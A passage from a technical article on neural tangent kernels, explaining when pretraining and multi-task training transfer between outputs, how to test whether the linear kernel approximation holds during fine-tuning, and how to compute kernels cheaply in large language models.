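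The worked example has two tasks and two input coordinates. The second task has four training points, (1, 2), (−1, −2), (2, 4) and (−2, −4), with targets 1, −1, 2 and −2. Because the points lie on one line, they do not determine how much each coordinate matters. When the network trains on this task alone with a very small λ, it learns (x₁ + 2x₂)/5. The first task has six points whose target is always x₂. When the network trains on both tasks, its output for the second task becomes x₂/2, which fits the four points equally well. At the new input (5, 0), the prediction for the second task changes from 1 to 0.

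This shows that infinite width alone does not rule out transfer. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the result describes exact minimisers of the regularised loss, and gradient descent may stop at a different solution. The definition of transfer also includes any influence between tasks, even a harmful one. Transfer also depends on training the hidden layers. Heiss and colleagues show that if these layers stay random and only the head is trained, the penalty again splits into a separate term for each task.

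The two results look contradictory because minimising the regularised loss gives the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior, and very wide networks with such a prior behave like a fixed kernel with independent outputs. But Heiss and colleagues explain that finding the most probable weights and then widening the network gives a different function from widening the network first and then finding the most probable function.

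### Pretraining and the alternative scaling

The same cancellation occurs when tasks are learned one after the other. In the kernel limit, the tiny feature shifts during pretraining matter only because the gradient aligns them with the pretraining head's weights. A new random head's weights are unrelated to these shifts, so its n contributions, each of order 1/n, have random signs and add up to only about √n × 1/n = 1/√n.

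This explains Yang and Hu's theorem that pretraining does not help a new head in the kernel limit. If a pretrained and an untrained network get the same kind of new head and the same training on the second task, the difference between their outputs tends to zero at every input as the width grows. The result also holds when the new head is a deep network. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

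The theorem requires a new head. If the network keeps the old one, the output function retains what the network learned earlier. Yang and Hu tested this case on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, where a network has to learn new classes from a handful of examples. The kernel limit still did far worse than a limit with feature learning. On Word2Vec, a method for learning word vectors, the kernel limit did no better than chance on analogy questions.

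Their remedy, the maximal update parametrisation, changes how the initial weights and learning rates depend on the width. The table compares its orders of magnitude with those of the kernel scaling for a network of width n. The last two rows follow from the sizes of the weights and updates.

| | Kernel scaling | Maximal update |
|---|---|---|
| Initial head weight | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Effective backbone learning rate | baseline | n × baseline |
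| Shift of one feature in a step | 1/√n | 1 |
| Change of one head weight in a step | 1/n | 1/n |
| Cosine between two heads that one step creates | 1/n | 1 |

Smaller head weights make the gradient at the features √n times weaker, but the backbone's learning rate is n times higher, so each feature moves √n times as far. A new head then receives substantially different features. Heads that train together also become correlated, because each head's update is proportional to the feature vector and, under the maximal update scaling, as large as the initial weights. Two random heads still start almost orthogonal, but after one step on inputs with similar features they share a large component, whose sign depends on the errors in the two tasks.

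Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, calculate how much such a limit can gain. In their simplest model, a two-layer linear network trains on a source task with unlimited data. It then freezes its features and trains a new readout on a target task. Pretraining strengthens the kernel along the direction that predicts the source labels, by an amount χ = √(1 + γ²) − 1, where γ measures the strength of feature learning and is zero in the kernel regime. The test loss on the target task is, after rearranging their formula,

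(1 − ν) [1 − α² (1 − 1/(1 + χν)²)]

where ν, which is below 1, is the number of target examples divided by the input dimension, and α is the alignment of the two tasks. With ν = 0.5 and no feature learning, the loss is 0.5. With χ = 1, it falls to 0.22 for identical tasks and to 0.43 for α = 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 for unrelated ones. The unlimited source data matter here. When source data are scarce, Lauditi and colleagues find that pretraining can build sampling noise into the features and make the target task worse than training from scratch.

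### What restores transfer in practice

Ordinary networks violate the assumptions behind the zero-transfer result in several ways. Finite width leaves the random remainder of order 1/√n and allows feature learning. Fan and Wang trained a network with three hidden layers of width 800 on 1,000 examples. After training, the two leading eigenvectors of the matrix of inner products between the examples' features explained 96% of the variance in the labels. A second task with related labels could use these features from the start.

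Earlier training can also correlate the heads, and this effect does not shrink with width. If the weights of two rows have a correlation of 0.2, their inner product is about 0.2 at any n. That is roughly three times the typical value for random heads at n = 256 and thirteen times at n = 4096. Starting a new head as a copy of an old one gives a correlation of 1.

A language model has a shared readout, so two tasks often train the same outputs. The identity matrix in the limiting kernel pairs each token with itself, so training the model to predict a token in one context still changes that token's logit in another. For the usual calculation of the limit, Yang also requires the output layer to be random with mean zero, independent of all other parameters and not used elsewhere in the network. Many language models violate the last requirement by tying the readout to the input embeddings.

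Finally, the theorem assumes that the number of outputs stays fixed as the width n grows. The squared kernel entries between one task output and m auxiliary outputs sum to order m/n, which need not be small if m is comparable to n. Li and colleagues use this to explain distillation.

### Choosing a kernel and reading a zero

The empirical tangent kernel, computed at the weights from which the next training step will start, is the right choice for measuring transfer between separate heads. The limiting kernel is unsuitable, as is any approximation that multiplies one scalar kernel by the identity, because both set K_zh to zero by construction. That zero contains no information about the tasks, since it would be the same for two unrelated tasks as for two heads that both classify digits.

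A zero from the empirical kernel is informative, but only about the chosen inputs and the current weights. It means a small step on the update input will not change the observed output to first order. Later steps may still affect it, because the heads can become correlated and the features can change.

The cross-task kernel is rarely exactly zero in a finite network, but an analyst can judge whether it is small by comparing it with what random heads would produce. The analyst divides the cross-task kernel by the geometric mean of the two tasks' own kernels, counting only the backbone's contribution to each. For random heads, this ratio has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, where n is the number of features. With 256 features, chance would produce a ratio of about 0.05. With 4,096 features, the same ratio is about three standard deviations from zero, or a little over two if only half the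 neurons are active, so the heads are probably related.

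## Testing whether the linear approximation holds

If the kernel stays constant, the one-step equation extends to a whole training run. With squared loss, the run then has an exact solution, which an analyst can compare with the network's actual behavior.

### The closed-form solution for a whole run

Suppose we train h on n inputs and observe z at one other input. Let e be the vector of errors, h minus its target, on the n training inputs. K_hh is now the n × n kernel matrix of h on these inputs, and K_zh is the row of cross-task kernels that link z to each of them. One step changes e by about −η K_hh e and z by about −η K_zh e. If the steps are small, we can treat the number of steps t as continuous:

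de/dt = −η K_hh e and dz/dt = −η K_zh e

If K_hh is constant, the first equation has the solution e(t) = exp(−η K_hh t) e(0), so the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks by the factor exp(−ηλt). Putting this solution into the second equation and integrating from 0 to t gives

z(t) = z(0) − K_zh K_hh⁻¹ (I − exp(−η K_hh t)) e(0)

For small t, this reduces to the one-step equation multiplied by the number of steps. For large t, the exponential goes to zero and z ends at z(0) − K_zh K_hh⁻¹ e(0). This endpoint does not depend on the learning rate or the overall scale of the kernel, so a kernel that grows during training causes less prediction error than one that changes direction.

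The formula rests on five assumptions:

| Assumption | What breaks it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps | A learning rate that is not small compared with 1/λ | Replace the exponential with (I − ηK_hh)ᵗ |
| Constant K_hh and K_zh | Changes in the features or heads | Test for it, as described below |
| Plain gradient descent | Momentum, Adam, weight decay | Simulate the linearised model with the real optimiser |
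| Squared loss | Cross-entropy, whose derivative is not linear in the logits | Solve the two equations numerically |
| Invertible K_hh | Duplicate or nearly duplicate inputs | Use the pseudo-inverse |

Skipping the zero eigenvalues of K_hh, as the pseudo-inverse does, introduces no error here. An eigenvector with eigenvalue zero weights the output gradients so that they sum to zero, so K_zh also maps it to zero. Tiny eigenvalues cause more trouble, because inverting them amplifies numerical noise. Computing the factor (1 − exp(−ηλt))/λ separately for each eigenvalue is safer, because the factor never exceeds ηt.

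We can test the constant-kernel assumption on the two-by-two example, which had heads w_z = (1, 1) and w_h = (1, −0.5), K_zh = 0.5, and starting values h = 1 and z = 2. If w_h is frozen, K_hh stays at 1.25. For a target of h = 2, the formula gives a final z of 2 + 0.5/1.25 = 2.4, which is exactly right. If we also train w_h, K_hh starts at 2.25 and grows. The table compares the formula's final z with the true value for very small training steps.

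| w_h | Target for h | Predicted z | Actual z | K_hh, start to end | K_zh/K_hh, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 2 | 2.400 | 2.400 | 1.25 to 1.25 | 0.40 to 0.40 |
| Trained | 2 | 2.222 | 2.218 | 2.25 to 4.13 | 0.22 to 0.21 |
| Trained | 10 | 4.000 | 3.383 | 2.25 to 20.03 | 0.22 to 0.11 |

In the second row the kernel nearly doubles, but the prediction is off by only 0.004 because K_zh grows almost in proportion to K_hh. In the third row the initial error is nine times larger, the ratio of the two kernels halves, and the formula overestimates the side effect by 45%.

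### Four tests

The quickest check compares predicted and measured changes for a single step. It takes one step on h from a saved state, measures the change in z on a few hundred inputs and plots it against the kernel's predictions. The points should lie on a line through the origin with slope one. A line with the wrong slope usually means that the loss averages over the batch while the calculation sums, or the reverse. If the points scatter, the next step is to repeat the test with half the learning rate. If the error falls to about a quarter, the original step was too large for a first-order description. Otherwise, the likely cause is a mistake in the set-up, such as comparing an Adam step with a kernel for plain gradient descent. Very small steps can also disappear in the rounding of 16-bit arithmetic.

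To see whether the kernel stays constant over a run, compute it on fixed inputs before and after training and take the cosine

cos(K₀, K_t) = ⟨K₀, K_t⟩ / (‖K₀‖ ‖K_t‖)

where ⟨K₀, K_t⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Since the cosine does not register a change in size, the ratio of the two norms belongs next to it. A cosine well below one means that the kernel has turned.

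A cosine near one can still hide a change in transfer between tasks. Suppose two outputs each have a kernel of 1 with themselves and a cross-task kernel of 0.05. If training changes the 0.05 to −0.05, the transfer changes sign, but the cosine between the 2 × 2 kernel matrices before and after training is still 0.995. The cross-task block therefore needs a separate cosine.

Comparing the real network with its linearised model is a more direct test. The first version of this test inserts the real network's final weights into the Taylor expansion around its starting weights. The second trains the linearised model from the start on the same data, and is harder to pass because the linearised model has to find the endpoint itself. In the example with a target of 10, the first version reproduces z exactly, because z is linear in the only weights that both affect it and change. In the second version,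 the linearised model ends at 4.0 instead of 3.383. When the approximation fails, the difference between the two models' outputs grows during training, and the comparison should use z as well as h.

Finally, one can train from the same start at several learning rates, stop each run at the same loss, and compare z. The closed form depends on η and t only through their product, so the runs should pass through the same outputs. If the final z clearly differs between runs, either the steps are too large or the kernel has changed in a way that depends on the rate. With squared loss and full batches, the linearised model diverges once η exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of K_hh. If a real network trains stably above that limit, its kernel must have changed.

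### Prompts and a kernel for Adam

Malladi and colleagues ran versions of these tests on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using 16 or 64 training examples per class. Kernel regression, which fits the training data with a fixed kernel, consistently matched fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning showed kernel behaviour on 8 of them. They set generous thresholds by hand. Kernel regression had to reach 90% of the fine-tuned accuracy, and the linearised model had to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The kernel's entries could change by up to 200% on average, so a kernel that doubled everywhere would still count as fixed. The results are evidence that the kernel is often a useful guide to fine-tuning, but not that its numerical predictions are accurate.

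How closely the kernel matched fine-tuning depended heavily on the prompt. On tasks where fine-tuning with a prompt beat the kernel by only about 3 percentage points, using a new classifier head instead widened the gap to as much as 16. The kernel also failed on some tasks with prompts. On TREC, where the model has to identify the type of a question, fine-tuning with 16 examples per class reached 80.3% and the kernel 56.0%. Malladi and colleagues point out that the TREC prompt was little more than a colon, which gives the model almost no information about the task. The kernel also failed on MNLI and SNLI, where the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For neutral cases, the prompt joined the two sentences with "Maybe", which was ungrammatical. The other failures, QNLI and MPQA, also had awkward prompts.

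Their theorem suggests why this should matter. It assumes that an infinitely wide pretrained model with a suitable prompt already solves the task, so the loss derivative vanishes before fine-tuning begins. When a model has little to learn, its kernel tends to change little, as in the two-by-two example when the target was 2 rather than 10. But the learning rate can still move fine-tuning out of the kernel regime. This happened on AG News, a dataset of news articles classified by topic, when Adam used the learning rate that gave the best accuracy, even though the kernel solved the task.

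Malladi and colleagues also derived a kernel for the early phase of Adam, when each parameter moves by roughly the same amount whatever the size of its gradient. The change in z is then about −η sign(r) K, with

K(x_o, x_u) = ∇z(x_o) · sign(∇h(x_u))

for a single trained output. Suppose there are two shared parameters, ∇h is (0.1, 2) and ∇z is (−3, 1). The ordinary kernel is −0.3 + 2 = 1.7, but the sign-based one is −3 + 1 = −2, so the two optimisers push z in opposite directions. If we train z and observe h instead, the sign-based kernel is −0.1 + 2 = 1.9. Under Adam, the effects in the two directions can therefore differ even for tiny steps. The formula does not extend to late training, where each Adam step depends on the whole history of gradients.

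### Keeping the weights near the start

If the linear approximation is accurate when the parameters move only a little, penalising movement should make it more accurate. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add ½λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ₀ is the pretrained weights and λ is the strength of the penalty. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small low-rank addition to each chosen one. The CoLA task is to classify sentences as grammatical or not, and the SST-2 task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In the table, "moved" is the distance of the trained parameters from their starting values, and "gap" is the distance between the outputs of the real and linearised models.

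| λ | CoLA moved | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 moved | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.280 | 1.06 | 74.59% | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.350 | 1.12 | 79.57% | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2% |
| 5 | 0.404 | 1.39 | 80.44% | 0.369 | 2.635 | 91.5% |
| 2 | 0.526 | 1.25 | 79.38% | 0.424 | 2.957 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.615 | 1.27 | 80.24% | 0.520 | 3.217 | 92.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.695 | 1.32 | 80.15% | 0.700 | 3.331 | 93.0% |
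| 0.1 | 0.822 | 1.28 | 80.15% | 1.589 | 3.397 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 79.67% | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6% |

A strong penalty brings the two models closer, and up to λ = 10 it reduces accuracy only slightly. But the gap between them does not always shrink as the penalty grows. On SST-2, removing the last of the penalty lets the parameters move 59% further, from 1.589 to 2.519, but the gap falls from 3.397 to 2.791. On CoLA, the gap rises and falls between λ = 5 and λ = 0.1. The distance the parameters move is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the gap.

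Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between the network and its linearised model. The bound grows with training time, even when the penalty confines the weights to a fixed region, so it gives limited reassurance about long runs. One reason it grows is that the proof compares a penalised network with a linearised model that has no penalty, so the penalty itself can make the two diverge. The proof also assumes squared loss and gradient descent, while the experiments used cross-entropy and AdamW.

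*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, the kernel of a fully connected network of width n stays within order 1/√n of its pretrained value throughout fine-tuning. The constant factor in this bound includes the initial error divided by the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. In the experiments of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, that eigenvalue was almost always close to zero, which would make such a bound very loose at realistic widths.

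### Stable direction, changing size

In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked the kernels of two much larger models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which have about eight billion parameters each. They trained the models with LoRA for ten epochs (passes through the training data) on financial, medical, legal and psychological tasks, and repeated each run three times. The kernel's size changed, but its cosine with the initial kernel was mostly above 0.99. Training all the parameters instead of LoRA's additions gave somewhat lower cosines on the financial task, down to 0.985 for Qwen3-8B.

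Wang and colleagues prove that, up to an error term, a run of this kind follows the dynamics of the initial kernel, but faster when the kernel grows and slower when it shrinks. If the cosine is at least 1 − ε, the error term is at most √(2ε)/(1 − ε) times the product of the learning rate, the norm of the initial kernel and the norm of the loss derivative. This product is the largest change that a kernel of that norm could cause, so the error term is at most 14% of that change at a cosine of 0.99 and 4.5% at 0.999. A cross-task effect is often much smaller than the largest possible change, so the error term can be larger than the effect.

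The cosine was lower in some runs and epochs than the averages suggest. In one LoRA run on the financial task, the cosine for the Llama model was 0.959 after the first epoch and 0.999 after the second. The kernel had changed direction and then mostly changed back, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the change. For Qwen3-8B on medical questions, the average cosine fell to 0.979 in the tenth epoch, and the runs varied widely. At learning rates of 0.0002 and 0.002, the cosine stayed above 0.998 for 50 epochs, but at 0.02 the run diverged.

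These kernels also combine all the outputs into one number for each pair of inputs. That suits Wang and colleagues, who choose training examples, but the cosine then contains no separate information about the entries that link one task's outputs to another's. As the 2 × 2 example showed, those entries can reverse while the overall cosine barely changes.

Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, found lower values in LLaMA-3-8B, another model of this size. The weights drifted by less than 1.1% on average in every group of parameters, but the cosine between the old and new kernels was 0.95 to 0.99 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and 0.92 to 0.97 on the harder science questions of ARC-Challenge. At a cosine of 0.92, the new kernel's component perpendicular to the old kernel is 43% as large as its component along it. Kowsher and Chen treat small weight drift as only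 indirect evidence of linearity, since a small change in the parameters can still rotate the kernel.

Nearly all of the drop in cosine with the initial kernel on ARC-Challenge came in the first epoch. From the first epoch to the fourth, the cosine changed by only 0.0015 on average, which is a good reason to recompute the kernel early. The kernel may still have changed direction after the first epoch, because it can do so while its angle to the initial kernel stays the same. The cosine between the first-epoch and fourth-epoch kernels would show whether it did. Kowsher and Chen tracked a kernel made of inner products between hidden states, the internal vectors of the model. In the notation used for shared readouts, this corresponds to g(x_o) · g(x_u), not to the feature kernel K_g, which accounts for all the transfer between separate heads.

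A weaker assumption may be enough for some questions. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) assumes only that the relative strength of the interactions between tokens stays about the same, and only for supervised fine-tuning over limited horizons. This can be enough to rank the training examples that affect a behaviour most, but not to estimate the size of the effect.

### Where the approximation breaks down

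Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, inserted the final weights of publicly released models into the Taylor expansion around the models they were trained from. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) trains a model on rewards for answers that a program can check.

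| Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Training | KL divergence | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B-Preview | Reinforcement | 0.052 | 79.3% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement | 0.125 | 45.5% |
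| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised | 17.946 | 69.5% |

A KL divergence of 12.73, in natural logarithms, means that the linearised model typically gives the fine-tuned model's tokens a probability more than 300,000 times too low. With an error that large, it cannot predict the fine-tuned model's behaviour. This was also the easier version of the test, because the linearised model was given the correct final weights. The last row is further evidence that the share of unchanged weights is an unreliable guide to whether the approximation holds. Klear-Reasoner had the largest divergence of all, although 69.5% of its weights were unchanged, a higher share than in two of the reinforcement-learning models.

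Supervised fine-tuning can stay in the kernel regime, and reinforcement learning can begin to leave it. Wang and colleagues found a stable kernel when they fine-tuned on small sets of domain examples, whereas the two supervised runs trained models extensively on reasoning data. The amount and novelty of the training data probably explain much of the difference. When Nguyen and colleagues extended reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linear approximation began to break down, and the model gradually got worse at easy problems. This is a problem for studying side effects, because the approximation was becoming unreliable as the forgetting grew.

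Large learning rates can also change the kernel in a systematic way. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability*, measured how well the kernel matrix K matches the vector of training targets y by

yᵀKy / (‖y‖² ‖K‖)

The alignment between the kernel K and the targets is high when the targets lie along the leading eigenvectors of K, which are the directions that the network learns fastest. One study trained linear networks, fully connected networks and small image transformers from the same initial weights at different learning rates, stopping at about the same loss. The final kernel matched the targets better at larger learning rates, whereas a fixed kernel would have given the same alignment at every rate.

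The change happens at the edge of stability. During training, the kernel's largest eigenvalue tends to rise to roughly 2/η, with the appropriate scaling of the loss, and then oscillate around that value. The match with the targets improved mostly while the eigenvalue was falling. In the fully connected network, the match rose by 0.0287 over six steps of one such fall, then dropped by 0.021 over the next fifteen steps as the eigenvalue rose again. Jiang and colleagues explain the mechanism mathematically for a two-layer linear network.

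Training h can therefore turn the kernel towards h's own targets, so a second task with related targets may benefit more than the initial kernel predicts. Jiang and colleagues trained networks from scratch, mostly with full-batch gradient descent, so their results don't contradict the stable kernels that Wang and colleagues found in pretrained models. Their results are still a reason to include a learning-rate sweep in the tests, because two runs can reach the same training loss with different kernels, and so different effects on the other task.

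### When to recompute the kernel and when to give it up

A short pilot run on the real data, with the real optimiser and learning rate, is the best way to decide whether the linear approximation holds. All comparisons should use the observed task's outputs and the cross-task block of the kernel.

| Result of the pilot run | What to do |
|---|---|
| One-step predictions hold, the cross-task block keeps its direction, and the separately trained linearised model ends close to the real one | Use the initial kernel for runs of similar length, with a rescaled clock if its size changes |
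| One-step predictions hold at every checkpoint, but the cross-task block turns between them | Recompute the kernel at checkpoints and add up the predicted changes |
| One-step predictions fail at the learning rate in use, or the block turns too much between any checkpoints one can afford | Give up the approximation, train the network and measure the outputs |

No single error threshold suits every analysis. An analyst who only needs the sign of a large effect can accept an error of 30%, but an error of 5% can hide a small effect. The gap between the real and linearised models should therefore be small relative to the predicted change in z, rather than to the outputs as a whole.

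If the kernel needs recomputing, Kowsher and Chen's results suggest placing the first checkpoints early in the first epoch, when most of the turning took place. Each new kernel requires more computation, which can be considerable in a large model. In distillation, the student's kernel must also stay aligned with the teacher's training for the effect to last.

Recomputing the kernel also changes what the analysis can be used for. With the initial kernel, one can forecast a side effect before training on the new data. A kernel from step 500 exists only after 500 steps, when one could simply measure z. One can still use it to predict the next stretch of training and to identify which examples caused a change that has already happened.

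## Computing the kernel in large networks

Recomputing the kernel at several checkpoints is practical only if each computation takes little time and memory, and the direct method needs too much memory in a large network. Take a language model with P = 1 billion parameters and a vocabulary of V = 100,000 tokens. Each input is one context whose next token the model predicts, so its Jacobian has V × P = 10¹⁴ entries. At four bytes per entry, the Jacobian takes up 400 terabytes for one input and 400 petabytes for N = 1,000 inputs. The kernel has V² entries for one pair of inputs (40 gigabytes) and N²V² entries for all pairs among the 1,000 (40 petabytes).

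The computing time is just as bad. Backpropagation produces one row of the Jacobian at a time, so each input takes 100,000 backward passes, and multiplying two Jacobians then takes V²P = 10¹⁹ multiplications. Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022) point out in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* that a program can go through the network layer by layer without storing a whole Jacobian. This saves memory but does not reduce the number of multiplications.

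Because logits are linear in the features, an analyst can compute the feature kernel K_g and then multiply it by the readout matrix, with no approximation. With 2,000 features and 100,000 logits, this takes 2,000 backward passes per input instead of 100,000. The table gives the storage per input for this method and the less demanding ones below.

| Stored for each input | Size | Backward passes |
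|---|---|---|
| Full Jacobian | 400 TB | 100,000 |
| Jacobian of 2,000 features | 8 TB | 2,000 |
| One gradient | 4 GB | 1 |
| One LoRA gradient (0.5% of the parameters) | 20 MB | 1 |
| One gradient projected to 8,192 numbers | 33 kB | 1 |
| Hidden states of 24 blocks and the prediction error | about 0.6 MB | 0 |

### One gradient product for two losses

Many questions about transfer can be answered without computing the whole kernel. To tell whether a step on one loss lowers another, it is enough to compute their gradient alignment, which is the inner product of their gradients. This takes one backward pass and a 4-gigabyte vector for each loss. Because gradients add, the average gradient over a thousand examples still fits in one vector.

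This keeps only a single number, which has the limitations described earlier. For behaviour the model already gets right, it is better to replace the observed loss with another scalar, such as the difference between the logits of two competing answers.

### Kernel-vector products

Automatic differentiation can return the change in every output for about the same cost. Ordinary backpropagation is a vector-Jacobian product: it computes J_h(x_u)ᵀ r, a direction in parameter space, without building the Jacobian. A Jacobian-vector product starts from such a direction and returns the rate at which every output changes along it. Chaining the two gives

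K_zh(x_o, x_u) r = J_z(x_o) [J_h(x_u)ᵀ r]

For the example model, this is the change in all 100,000 logits, up to the factor −η. Novak and colleagues estimate that each of the two products takes about as long as a forward pass. The result is exact to first order and includes the cross-task entries, but it holds for only one error vector r. A new target or update input requires a new calculation.

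Reusing one gradient across many inputs avoids storing a separate gradient for each. To find the effect of one update on 1,000 observed inputs, we compute the update's gradient once, then take a Jacobian-vector product with it at each observed input. To compare 1,000 candidate updates by their effect on one observed loss, we compute the gradient of the observed loss once, then differentiate each candidate's loss along it. For Adam with fixed step sizes, we multiply each entry of the gradient by its parameter's step size before taking these derivatives.

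Repeating the product for every output gives the full block. With a context of 100 tokens, a forward pass of the example model takes about 10¹¹ multiplications, so 100,000 products take a few times 10¹⁶, compared with 10¹⁹ for multiplying the Jacobians. The advantage shrinks with many inputs, because this method repeats the passes for every pair of inputs. Novak and colleagues also propose structured derivatives, which use patterns inside each layer's Jacobian. For example, the Jacobian of a matrix multiplication consists of zeros and repeated copies of the layer's input, so the program needs to keep only one copy. Their methods handle full 1,000 × 1,000 blocks for ImageNet classifiers, but a vocabulary of 100,000 makes each block 10,000 times larger.

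### Fewer parameters

Since the kernel is a sum over parameters, one can compute it for only a few layers. The result is exact if training changes only those layers. Otherwise the sum is missing terms, and because cross-task terms can be positive or negative, leaving some out can change the sign of the total.

Restricting the calculation to LoRA's parameters saves much more. Wang and colleagues report that the LoRA gradient in Llama3-8B-Instruct has about 0.5% as many entries as the full gradient. If the model will be trained with LoRA, the kernel over these parameters is the correct one rather than an approximation.

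LoRA adds a product BA to a weight matrix, usually starting with B at zero and A random. While B is zero, A has no gradient, and the gradient of B is the full matrix's gradient multiplied by Aᵀ. The initial LoRA kernel is therefore, up to scale, a random projection of the full fine-tuning kernel for the chosen matrices. It excludes layers without a LoRA addition, which often include the readout.

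### One number in place of the output block

The pseudo-kernel of *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* replaces the V × V block for two inputs with a single number:

k(x_o, x_u) = ∇s(x_o) · ∇s(x_u), with s(x) = (f₁(x) + … + f_V(x))/√V

This method needs one backward pass per input. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it reduces the kernel's memory from 1.8 terabytes to about 18 gigabytes.

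Multiplying out the product shows that k is the sum of all entries in the block, divided by V. If the block is a multiple of the identity matrix, k is that multiple. For a randomly initialised network of width n, the paper proves that the relative error of using k times the identity is of order 1/√n. The proof doesn't cover trained networks, and in the paper's experiments the exact and approximate kernels grew more different during training, both in size and in their largest eigenvalues. Surprisingly, kernel regression gave almost the same predictions with either kernel after 50 epochs.

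The off-diagonal entries of k times the identity are zero, so it cannot show transfer between separate heads. In classifiers, it has the further weakness that the sum of the logits measures a shift common to all of them. This shift does not affect the probabilities, and the cross-entropy error has no component in that direction because its entries sum to zero. The pseudo-kernel is therefore informative about the probabilities only if the other directions in the block behave in the same way.

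Wang and colleagues use the same sum, without the factor 1/√V, in models with eight billion parameters. They found cosines below 0.02 between the gradients of different outputs and argue that the terms pairing different outputs are small enough to preserve the ranking of examples. Small cosines don't establish this unless those terms also cancel, because there are so many of them. With 100,000 outputs of similar gradient length, about ten billion terms pair different outputs, while 100,000 pair an output with itself. If every pair of different outputs had a cosine of +0.02, their terms would add up to about 2,000 times the sum of the terms that pair an output with itself.

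The method selected useful data. Wang and colleagues used it to choose 9,000 general examples, which they added to 1,000 examples from a specialised domain, such as medicine or law. Average scores rose by 8.7 points for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 5.1 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.8 and 0.9 from the domain examples alone. Randomly chosen general examples also helped, so some of that gain would have come from any extra data. The selection score contains no loss derivative, so it ranks examples by how strongly they interact with the domain data and cannot separate helpful interactions from harmful ones.

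### Random projection and LESS

Random projection reduces the dimension of each gradient while approximately preserving inner products. It multiplies each gradient by a k × P matrix of random +1 and −1 entries and divides by √k, using the same matrix for every input. For two nearly perpendicular gradients a and b, the typical error in the inner product is |a||b|/√k. With k = 8,192, the error in their cosine is about 0.011. This is small compared with a cosine of 0.5 but too large to measure a cosine of 0.01 reliably, and the transfer between separate heads can be that weak.

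*LESS* (Xia, Malladi et al., 2024) combines projection with LoRA to choose training data for a target task. The method first fine-tunes the model on a random 5% of the data for four epochs, saving a checkpoint after each. At every checkpoint, it computes each candidate's gradient, converts it into the update that Adam would make, and projects it to 8,192 dimensions. A candidate's score is the cosine similarity between this update and the average gradient of a few target examples, weighted by the learning rate and summed over checkpoints.

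The raw inner product of two gradients strongly favours short answers, because the loss of an answer is an average over its tokens, and the gradient of an average over more tokens tends to have a smaller norm. Using the cosine instead removes this bias, but it also discards information about how much the loss will change.

Computing the gradients of about 270,000 candidates took 48 hours on one A100 processor, and the stored gradients occupied 17.7 gigabytes. Ranking the candidates for a new target then takes less than a minute. Averaged over three benchmarks, Llama-2-7B scored 49.3 after training on the selected 5%, 46.0 after training on a random 5%, and 49.6 after training on all the candidates.

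Without the initial fine-tuning, the average was 46.2, barely better than random choice. That comparison used plain gradients because the untrained model had no saved Adam state. The change of optimiser probably explains little of the drop, because plain gradients averaged 49.7 and the Adam version 50.5 in an ablation of LESS that Ren and colleagues cite. Using one checkpoint instead of four gave an average of 47.8. Xia and colleagues suspect that the gradients change a lot at the start of fine-tuning, which is another reason to recompute the kernel early.

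Data selected using scores from Llama-2-7B was also useful for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. A smaller or different model can therefore replace the target model for ranking examples, but this result does not show that it can estimate the size of an effect. The scores also ignore interactions among the selected examples, so two identical examples get the same score even though the second probably adds less.

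### Distilled kernels

*Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (Mahowald, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compresses the data as well as the gradients. It replaces the training images with a much smaller synthetic set, which cuts the number of gradients by a factor of 20 to 100. It then applies a random projection to the gradients and combines them into a still smaller set that spans the main directions of the kernel. Together, these steps reduce computation and storage by a factor of up to about 100,000.

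The main experiment used ResNet-18, a modest-sized image classifier, on ImageNette, which has ten classes. Kernel regression with only five distilled gradients classified 76% of test images correctly. This is impressive compression, but the regression agreed with the network on only 78% of the images.

The method has two drawbacks for transfer analysis. Mahowald and colleagues compute a separate kernel for each class, pairing each logit only with itself, so the kernel entries between different outputs are missing. The synthetic inputs also make it hard to trace an effect to a real training example. One could distil a cross-task kernel in a similar way, but the results for single classes do not show how accurate it would be. The paper also does not test language models.

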